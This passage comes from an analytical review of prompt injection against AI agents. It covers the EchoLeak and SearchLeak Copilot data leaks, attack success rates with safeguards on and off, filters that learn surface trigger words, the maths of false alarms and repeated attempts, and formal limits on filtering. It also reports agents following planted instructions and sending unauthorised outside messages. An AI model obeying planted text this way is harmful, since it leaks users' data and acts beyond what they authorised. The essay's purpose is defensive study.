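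Like the automated attackers, contestants can fail hundreds of times without being blocked, and the organisers also tell them what the user has asked for. Dziemian and colleagues describe the attack success rates they measured as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because although participants knew more than most outsiders would, they had only three weeks and modest prizes. A criminal group that expects to steal millions could spend far more on one target. It could also spread an attack over several messages, which the contest didn't allow.

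Contest goals also differ from those of real attackers. Organisers choose actions that software can check, such as sending a fixed word to a fixed address, and give every participant the same list of goals. A thief can choose the company, agent and action that offer the most money for the least effort.

Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low success rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside texts a day. But a rate of 0.5% applies only to texts that people wrote to hijack the agent, and most emails and web pages are harmless. How many agents attackers hijack in practice also depends on how many hostile texts reach them, which a contest can't measure.

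## Reports from deployed products

A commercial product usually has more ways for outside text to get in and for private data to get out than the agents researchers set up for contests and laboratory tests. The best-documented failures are two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails, files and calendars for its employees.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft in January 2025. It let an outsider make Copilot leak private data from someone's Microsoft 365 services by sending that person a single email. The victim didn't have to click on anything.

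Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and all of them failed. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists a detector for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy that limited where images could come from. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) quotes Aim Labs as saying the detector was easy to bypass.

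The detector relied on wording, which an attacker can vary endlessly. The link filter and the browser policy were fixed rules, which cover only the cases their developers thought of. Although fixed rules ought to be more dependable, an attacker who finds a gap in one can exploit it every time.

Extra layers can help less than one would expect from multiplying their miss rates. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would pass all three. An attacker who can study each layer and look for its gaps has much better odds.

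Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot*. The public record followed on 11 June, and Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in everyday use, not that a criminal used it.

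### SearchLeak

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to make Copilot leak data. The flaw, SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), affected the search function in the enterprise version. According to The Next Web, it exposed calendar entries, indexed files and emails, which could include login codes.

This time the victim had to click a link, which led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary filters for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it. Varonis needed three flaws, one of which let Copilot treat text in the link as a request from the user.

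Microsoft rated the flaw critical in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, but gave it a severity score of 6.5, partly because the attack needed a click. Microsoft also recorded that nobody had exploited the flaw, that the fix was already complete and that customers didn't need to act. According to McCann's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* (2026), Varonis waited until after the fix to publish its technical account.

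In August, Townsend (2026) reported in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* that researchers had got past both assistants' safeguards by hiding malicious instructions in encrypted text.

### More paths than one filter can cover

AgentDojo's attack texts arrive only in tool outputs, but real products have many more ways for attacks to enter and data to leave. Microsoft (2025) explains that injected instructions can arrive in web pages, emails, shared documents and tool results, and also in images, audio or video if the model accepts them. Data can leave through a tool call, a link in the answer, or content that the user's browser loads when it displays the answer.

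A filter at one point in the agent's loop doesn't check data that takes another route. The Minimizer, for example, checks what the agent sends to its tools, so it wouldn't catch data that leaves when the browser displays the final answer, which is how data could leave Copilot in both cases. The Sanitizer checks what tools return, so it wouldn't catch an instruction that arrives in a link and looks like the user's own request.

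SearchLeak also breaks these filters' assumption that the user's request is honest, since the attacker can write the request. Text that users paste in raises the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model resisted injections at least as well as Claude Opus 5 in every test the company published. But it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users had pasted in. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) contrasts this weakness with the model's improvement on web pages and tools.

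### Why case reports can't give a failure rate

EchoLeak and SearchLeak show that the attacks were possible, but not how often such attacks would succeed. Calculating a success rate requires the number of hostile messages that reached Copilot and the number its safeguards stopped, and neither report gives these numbers.

Researchers also have more reason to publish a successful attack than failed attempts, which makes products look weaker than they are. But criminals don't announce their successes, and victims may not notice a theft that didn't require them to click on anything. Nobody knows how far these two biases cancel out.

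Neither Copilot case has a known victim. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's national cyber agency, ThaiCERT, describes SearchLeak as a research demonstration. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards still has an entry for the flaw, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), so counting such entries as crimes would overstate the harm so far.

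The two cases also don't show that Copilot is less secure than its competitors. Microsoft published the SearchLeak advisory for transparency, although customers had nothing to install. If another company fixed a similar flaw on its servers without telling anyone, the flaw wouldn't appear in the public record.

### Attack rates with safeguards on and off

Developers can measure how often attacks succeed by attacking their own products. Among large developers, Anthropic publishes the most detail, in the system cards that accompany its models. Its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 compares several models with and without safeguards against injection. The main safeguard is a detector made up of "probes" that inspect tool outputs and flag suspected injections. In the browser test, Anthropic used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

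The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned on. The last column shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt got past the safeguards.

| Test | Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on | Scenarios broken with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, older attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
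| Coding, newer attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Coding, newer attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Computer screen | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Computer screen | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In the coding tests, the probes stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on these two models. They helped Claude Sonnet 5 much less, cutting the newer attacker's success rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%. How much a detector helps therefore depends on the model it protects, as it did when Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard with different agents. In the computer-screen test, so few attacks succeeded even without the probes that they could make little difference.

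The choice of attacker affected the results even more than the probes did. Both coding attackers are versions of Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, and were tested on the same 40 scenarios. The newer version, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks, had a 90.93% success rate against an unprotected Opus 5, compared with 2.68% for the older one. As in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, a weaker attacker made the model look much safer.

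These rates don't measure the risk to an ordinary user, because Gray Swan trained both attackers on the test scenarios and gave each 200 attempts per scenario. As in the contests, the success rate per attempt is much lower than the share of scenarios broken. With the probes running, the newer attacker succeeded in 12.80% of attempts against Fable 5.1 but broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once.

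The perfect browser scores come from a static test, which is easier to pass. Anthropic took attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and ran them on the newer ones. Nobody revised the attacks after they failed against auto mode. Anthropic warns in the same card that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), an AI-written summary of a post by Willison, reports that in August 2026 one attack got past auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80% of the time.

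### A safeguard that opened a gap

Anthropic's coding results also include a case where one safeguard made hijacking easier. Fable 5.1 has separate classifiers for requests that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. When the cyber classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and that model was much easier to hijack.

Against the newer coding attacker, with the probes off, about 64% of requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. The attacker succeeded in nearly nine out of ten of those requests and in none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier decided which requests to pass on and may have left weaker attacks with Fable 5.1. Similarly, in the browser test, 21 of the 29 attacks that succeeded without safeguards came after a switch to an older model.

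Gray Swan's benchmark, a fixed set of attacks that reuses texts from its contests, hadn't revealed this problem. Its attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time when an older model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. Shade probably found the problem because Gray Swan had trained it against earlier Claude models. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

EchoLeak involved gaps in separate layers, but here each part worked as intended. The classifier forwarded requests it flagged as risky to the older model, which answered them. The weakness came from the connection between the two, so testing Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed it.

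### Comparing products over time

Anthropic's earlier figures suggest that its safeguards have improved. When the company released its browser extension for Claude more widely, Anthropic published results for three versions of the same product:

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
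| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards made almost no difference to Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, while the improved ones stopped at least four-fifths of successful attacks on every model. The attacker in this test was adaptive and had 100 attempts per environment. But Anthropic describes it as trying and combining techniques already known to work, so a more inventive attacker might have done better.

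Results also improved for agents that operate a computer screen. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 57.1% of scenarios within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on. That figure matches 8 of 14 scenarios, and the September test also had 14. If both tests used the same scenarios, the number failed with safeguards on fell from 8 for Opus 4.6 to 1 for Opus 5.

Other comparisons between releases are less reliable because the tests change. VentureBeat reported a browser attack success rate of 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The first figure is almost four times the one for the older Opus 4.5. Newer models generally resist injections better, so the likely reason is a harder set of attacks.

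Optimistic headlines can also become outdated when tests get harder. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios and had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The benchmark rate was 4.8% in the September card, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Fable 5.1's rate on the enlarged benchmark was 1.0%. Smaller models have improved too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported progress by Claude Haiku 5.5 in October.

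Comparing Anthropic with its competitors is harder. The injection test in OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 used known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI reported a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. A high score against known attacks has the same limits as a high score on AgentDojo's standard template.

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google regularly tests its office products. The company collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then uses software to generate variants, some for training the defences and others for testing them. It runs the tests in Gmail, Docs and other apps with each defence on and off, which is the right way to measure what a defence adds. But Gavish gives no rates.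 The test attacks are also variants of ones Google already knows, so a good result wouldn't show how the defences handle a new technique.

Microsoft gives no attack rates in its 2025 account of Copilot's defences. The best public evidence on Microsoft's detector comes from a contest the company ran on an email assistant, but that assistant was much simpler than Copilot.

### Attacks in the wild

To see how often people try these attacks, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, and published its findings in April 2026. Software first looked for phrases common in injections. Google's Gemini model then checked whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

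Most of the text that matched was harmless, because it came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Among the genuine attempts, the researchers found several kinds:

- **Pranks:** Some authors had hidden instructions that would change an assistant's tone.
- **Guidance for summaries:** Others asked AI systems to add useful context when summarising the page.
- **Promotion:** Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over their competitors.
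- **Keeping AI away:** Some sites told agents not to read the page, and at least one tried to waste their resources.
- **Theft and damage:** A small number of texts tried to steal data or delete a user's files.

The attempts at theft were less sophisticated than the promotional ones. Google found no significant number of advanced attacks, even though researchers had published working techniques in 2025. Many of the malicious texts looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google thought the destructive ones were unlikely to work.

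However, malicious texts became 32% more common between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no count, so this could be a large increase or a small one from a low base. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that the security company Forcepoint published its own findings on real injections in the same week. Forcepoint's researchers also relied partly on known phrases to find them.

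That method tends to find crude attacks and miss skilled ones, such as the routine-looking workplace notes that succeeded in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The archive also leaves out most social media and any page behind a login. An attacker targeting one company would more likely send an email or share a document, which a scan of the public web would miss. Google's results are therefore good evidence that crude attempts are common among the injections on public pages, but they do little to show that skilled attacks are rare.

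Promotion may be a more immediate problem than theft, because a company can profit from it without breaking into anything. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, an executive clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. Weeks later, the executive's assistant strongly recommends a particular supplier, and the company signs a contract worth millions. Most of the benchmarks and contests test for a forbidden action, such as a payment or a leaked message, so they would miss an attack that only changes the assistant's advice.

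A filter is also less useful when real attacks are rare, because most of its alarms can be false. If one email in a million contains an injection and a detector wrongly flags one harmless email in a thousand, it would raise about a thousand false alarms for every real attack. Companies may then loosen the filter or turn it off, even if it performs well on a benchmark where every test case contains an attack.

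### What developers and officials advise

Developers that sell these products don't claim to have solved the problem. Gavish writes that you don't "solve" injection and move on. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder noted. Microsoft says it tries to design Copilot so that a successful injection does no harm, rather than relying on blocking every one. It limits which data Copilot can reach, blocks known routes for leaking data and asks the user to approve some actions. It advises other developers to assume that injections will get through.

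This strategy can fail too. Some of the safeguards that EchoLeak bypassed were meant to stop data from leaving after an injection had worked. Microsoft says that when a researcher reports a route for data to leave, it also looks for variants. SearchLeak came about a year after the EchoLeak fix, so Microsoft hadn't closed every route.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in December 2025. David C, its technical director for platforms research, objects in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to the comparison that NIST and others make between prompt injection and SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Developers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but current language models have no such separation. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely.

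The guidance tells buyers to beware of any product marketed as a way to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce the risk. It recommends setting fixed limits on what an agent can do instead of relying only on keeping malicious text away from the model. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

David C also advises companies to log what their agents read and which tools they call. An attacker will probably need several attempts, and failed tool calls could reveal the attack before an attempt succeeds. Logs that record both failed and successful attacks would also let a company estimate how often its safeguards work.

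## Why filters that read text stay vulnerable

Text filters, whether small detectors or full language models, keep failing against attackers who adapt. The causes lie partly in language itself, partly in how developers train filters, and partly in what users ask agents to do. Small error rates make the problem worse because they add up when an agent reads a lot of text or an attacker makes many attempts.

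### No grammar to separate instructions from data

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website lets customers look up an order by name. If the program pastes whatever a customer types into its query, a customer who types SQL commands can change what the query does. David C writes that this attack is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. Parameterised queries prevent it. The program first fixes the structure of the query, with a blank for the name, and then supplies the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command.

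Narisetty and colleagues list similar fixes for other attacks in which data runs as a command. For example, a processor can block code from running in memory meant for data, and a website can encode visitors' text so that browsers display it instead of running it. In each case, developers solved the problem by adding a structural boundary, not by getting better at recognising malicious input.

Parameterised queries work because SQL has a grammar, so software can tell a command from a value before running anything. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far. Filters that are language models have the same weakness, so an injection can target the filter as well as the agent.

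Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data wouldn't fully protect an agent. In the bill example, it would stop instructions in the file from adding a second payment, but the agent would still have to take the account number from the file. An attacker who changed that number would get the money without giving the agent any instruction.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should pay only if the approval is real, but the email's wording doesn't show whether it is. A defence that ignored every such claim would also block genuine approvals.

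Researchers tested detectors on 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that the user's assistant had authority to act, for example under company policy, and in the other it made an ordinary request, such as asking the user to confirm a meeting. The researchers scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random email with an authority claim as riskier than a random email without one. Guessing would score 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

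Even a well-made detector could get these scores, because the emails contained none of the usual injection wording and no detector could tell from an email alone whether its claim was true. The Sanitizer has an advantage because it also reads the user's request. If the user asked only for a summary, it can remove an invitation to send a reply. But it still can't check whether a department head approved a refund.

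David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a component that misuses its privileges because someone with fewer privileges has tricked it. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

### Detectors that learn surface features

Developers train a detector on texts labelled as safe or as attacks. If most of the attacks share certain words, the detector can score well by looking for those words. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, express this with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much A reveals about B. They expect trouble when

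I(surface feature; label) ≫ I(intent; label).

If the labels are correct, no surface feature can predict them better than the writer's intent does, because intent determines the label. But a surface feature only has to predict the label almost as well as intent, and be easier to learn, for the filter to rely on it instead.

The researchers tested five detectors on harmless text only, so every alarm was false. They started with 3,978 ordinary prompts, then used 113 prompts that each contained three words common in attacks, such as "override", and finally used the same 113 prompts with those words removed.

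| Detector | Ordinary safe prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are a fairer test of the trigger words than the first two, which compare different prompts. Li and colleagues emphasise the jump from the first column to the second, which is almost 50 points for LakeraGuard. In the last two columns, the trigger words account for only about 11 points of LakeraGuard's false alarms, so something else about the 113 prompts must have caused the rest. The evidence that the words cause false alarms is much stronger for ProtectAI, whose false alarms fell by 30 points without them. For Deepset, the difference is about one prompt.

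The study also tested agent models that developers had trained to resist injections. Attack examples often put the injection after the legitimate text, so a model might learn to reject whatever comes later. The researchers gave each model two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. After training with a method called StruQ, a Llama 3 model refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, up from 0.5% and 4% before the training.

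None of these tests measured missed attacks, but a detector that depends on certain words should miss attacks that avoid them, like the routine-looking workplace notes in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. A low false-alarm rate doesn't prove that a detector understands intent. Prompt Guard 2 had the fewest false alarms in these tests, but it missed most of AgentDojo's standard attacks when Ma and colleagues tested it.

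Surface features explain less about the Sanitizer's failures, because it is a prompted general-purpose language model with no special training on labelled attacks. Seven new templates still raised the success rate of attacks against it from zero to 12.5%. The model may have learned from its general training to associate injections with certain surface features, but nobody has run Li and colleagues' word-removal test on it.

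Li and colleagues suggest training detectors on harmless texts that look like attacks. This could reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't help when the same sentence is harmless in one situation and an attack in another.

### Tasks that leave the decision to outside text

Some users tell an agent exactly what to do, while others tell it to do whatever a document says. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks into three groups by how much they leave to outside text:

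- **Fully specified:** The user gives the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one written in the request.
- **Parameter-open:** The user names the action, but the agent has to find some details elsewhere. Paying the December bill belongs here, because the amount and payee are in the file.
- **Action-open:** The user leaves the action itself to outside text, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page.

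AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded in 54.2% of action-open cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones when PIGuard protected GPT-4o mini. The other filters showed a similar pattern. When ProtectAI protected Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the rates were 20.8% for action-open tasks, 6.3% for parameter-open tasks and 3.9% for fully specified ones.

A filter that looks for instructions can't easily distinguish an attack from legitimate text in an action-open task. When a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list, for example, every item is an instruction the agent is supposed to follow. A planted item can look like ordinary content and needn't tell the agent to abandon its task. The Sanitizer might also miss the planted item, because it removes instructions unrelated to the user's request, and every item on the list is related to that request.

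The agent itself is easier to hijack when the user leaves more of the task open, so filters don't create the gap between open and fully specified tasks. With no defence, AgentDojo's fixed template succeeded against GPT-4o mini in 87.5% of action-open cases, 63.9% of parameter-open cases and 43.3% of fully specified cases.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Ma and colleagues classified the tasks by hand, and the groups may differ in other ways, such as which tools the agent needs. The action-open group may also be very small. Its published rates would fit a group of 24 cases. In a group that size, 54.2% is 13 successful attacks, and one more or one fewer would change the rate by about 4 points.

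Agents can misjudge a loosely worded request even when nobody is attacking them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked for something the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and also for a message to be sent outside the company, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six. When the user also said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

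Earlier exchanges also helped. In another 300 scenarios, the user let the agent handle a certain kind of request from a particular sender, who later asked for something outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 29.9% of these requests when it had no history, but 7.0% after it had seen legitimate ones. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%.

Users can therefore lower the risk by being more specific about what they want and what the agent mustn't do. But many people use an agent so that they don't have to spell everything out.

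### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose that one tool output in 10,000 contains an injection, and that a detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. In a million outputs, there would be:

- 100 injections, of which the detector catches 99
- 999,900 harmless outputs, of which it flags 9,999

Fewer than 1% of its 10,098 alarms would be real. If r is the share of injections the detector catches, f the share of harmless outputs it flags and b the share of all outputs that contain an injection, then the share of alarms that are real is

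rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

In a benchmark where half the texts are attacks, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. When only one output in 10,000 contains an injection, half of its alarms would be real only if it flagged about one harmless output in 10,000, rather than one in 100 as in this example.

The one-in-10,000 rate is only an illustration. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched a snapshot of the public web for injections, but describes its results as a lower bound. It searched only text, so it missed injections in images, and some sites might show an injection only to AI agents. The rate in a company's inbox could be very different.

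The 1% false-alarm rate may be too low. The best of the five detectors that Li and colleagues tested flagged 7.4% of ordinary safe prompts. At that rate, a detector would raise about 74,000 false alarms per million outputs. Their prompts came from collections for testing safety filters, though, and everyday emails might cause fewer false alarms.

False alarms also build up within a single task. If an agent reads 50 harmless outputs and the detector has a 1% chance of flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If a flag stops the agent, more than a third of such tasks would fail with no attacker involved. A filter that removes only the suspicious sentence does less damage, but it may still remove something the agent needs.

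### Repeated attempts

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a detector misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of getting at least one past it. The agent would still have to follow the injection for the attack to work.

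Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on this older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. The formula predicts 38.2% for ten and 99.2% for 100. The table compares these results with newer ones. For the tests with 200 attempts, it shows the share of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once.

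| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding, older attacker, safeguards on | 0.39% | 200 | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older attacker, safeguards on | 2.05% | 200 | 98.4% | 45.0% |
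| Fable 5.1, coding, newer attacker, safeguards on | 12.80% | 200 | Almost 100% | 90.0% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and the last three rows come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card. The published rate is lower than the prediction in every row.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If attacks on Opus 4.5 had a 7.5% chance of succeeding per attempt in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, the overall success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, which almost exactly matches the published results. Other mixtures would fit too. For example, the remaining 37% of scenarios might be breakable with more than 100 attempts, which a test that stops at 100 can't rule out.

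Attempts that resemble one another have a similar effect, because if one fails, the next will probably fail too. An attacker who learns from failures can have the opposite effect. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the attacker broke scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon faster after the 150th query than before it, although the numbers are small.

Attacks succeed much less often against the newest models on some tests. The Decoder reported that the success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's newer benchmark fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample of similar attacks, the true rate could still be up to about 2.3% of scenarios, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes (0.977¹²⁹). The result would still be weak evidence about new kinds of attack.

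### Formal limits on filtering

Several mathematical results show that perfect filtering is impossible under certain assumptions. Many of these assumptions don't fit a filter like the Sanitizer.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, begin with Rice's theorem. No algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No filter can therefore correctly judge what every piece of code will do. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers may not be able to find the cases where a filter must fail. The theorem has little bearing on whether a filter can recognise an injection in a bill.

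They also prove a limit on output filters that holds for texts of limited length. The proof assumes that a model can encode its answer in any way the user asks, and that the user can decode it but the filter can't. Any permitted text could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so a consistent filter would have to allow everything or nothing.

In this proof the attacker is the user, but in an indirect injection the user is honest. A payment tool pays the account it is given without decoding anything, so the result matters more for data theft, where an outgoing message may reach an attacker who can decode it.

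Filtering is easier when the filter looks for fixed text and doesn't have to judge meaning. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter checking a model's answers against a list of known secrets let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. But such a filter can't determine whether a payment is legitimate, and it would miss an encoded secret because the encoded text wouldn't match the list.

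Another limit applies to filters that use much less computation than the model they protect. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) hides harmful instructions in time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. A powerful model can do enough computation to solve them, but the filter can't. The paper proves that, if secure time-lock puzzles exist, there are models for which no such filter can tell these harmful prompts from innocent ones.

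This may apply to small detectors such as Prompt Guard 2, but not to the Sanitizer in its main tests, where the filter and the agent both used GPT-4o. The theorem also shows only that vulnerable models exist. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) conceded in an earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but argued that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them.

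Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study filters that rewrite text before the model reads it. Let f(x) be a risk score for text x, which counts as safe if the score is below a threshold τ, and let D(x) be the rewritten text. They prove that D can't have all three of these properties:

- **Continuity:** Similar texts have similar rewrites.
- **Preserved utility:** Safe texts stay unchanged, so D(x) = x.
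- **Completeness:** Every rewritten text is safe, so f(D(x)) < τ.

A text that changes gradually from safe to unsafe must pass through a text z exactly on the threshold, where f(z) = τ. D leaves every safe text before z unchanged and is continuous, so it must leave z unchanged too. This means f(D(z)) = τ, which isn't below the threshold. The researchers checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

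The proof is correct but shows less than the paper's title suggests. The text that gets through may be only borderline. Proving that clearly unsafe texts get through requires the risk score to rise steeply near the threshold. The proof also treats movement from one text to another as gradual, which is an idealisation because real text is made of separate tokens. Bhatt and colleagues exclude yes-or-no detectors, filters on a model's output and systems with several parts.

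The result also has a version for separate texts, which shows that a complete filter must sometimes turn two different texts into the same one. A good Sanitizer should do this, for example by turning a bill with an injection and the same bill without one into the same clean text.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the argument that fits agents best. They imagine two situations that an agent cannot tell apart, even after checking everything it can. In one, the department head approved a refund, and in the other, an attacker made the approval up. The agent must therefore issue the refund with the same probability q in both. It carries out the attack with probability q and blocks the genuine refund with probability 1 − q, so lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount.

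This applies to any filter or model, however capable, but only when two such situations exist. The researchers say their theorem doesn't show that such situations always exist. An agent may be able to tell the two apart by looking up the approval in company records or asking the user, because either can provide information that isn't in the text.

### Raising the attacker's costs

An imperfect filter can still be useful. Narisetty and colleagues argue that filters can't guarantee security, but they don't claim that filters always fail, and they see value in them as one layer of defence. VentureBeat reported that safeguards cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against coding agents using Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% per attempt. If attempts were independent, the average number needed for one success (1 divided by the success rate) would rise from about 14 to about 48.

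Some attacks would then no longer be profitable. If each attempt costs an attacker one dollar, the payoff needed to break even rises from about $14 to $48, which might deter petty fraud but not an attempt to steal a company's payroll.

Extra attempts also give the defender more chances to notice the failed tool calls that David C advises companies to watch for. This helps only if somebody checks the alerts and blocks the sender, which is harder when nearly all alarms are false. Otherwise, a patient attacker can often still succeed. In the computer-screen test of Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

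The argument that filters make attacks take more effort is weaker when one text can reach many agents. If 1,000 agents read the same planted hotel review and it hijacks 2.09% of them, the attacker has hijacked about 21 agents by writing one review. Without the filter, it would have been about 70. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the filter also needs less effort.

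## Comparison with defences that restrict actions

An action-restricting defence limits which tool calls the agent can make, whatever it has read, instead of filtering the text. In the bill example, the agent may read a planted sentence telling it to send money to a stranger and try to obey, but software outside the model blocks the payment. Rewording the sentence helps the attacker only if a call that the rules allow can do harm.

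### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

CaMeL uses two language models, as Ma and colleagues explain in their AutoDojo paper. One sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from. Paying the bill would go roughly like this:

1. The first model reads the request and writes a short program that opens the file, extracts the account number and amount, and makes one payment.
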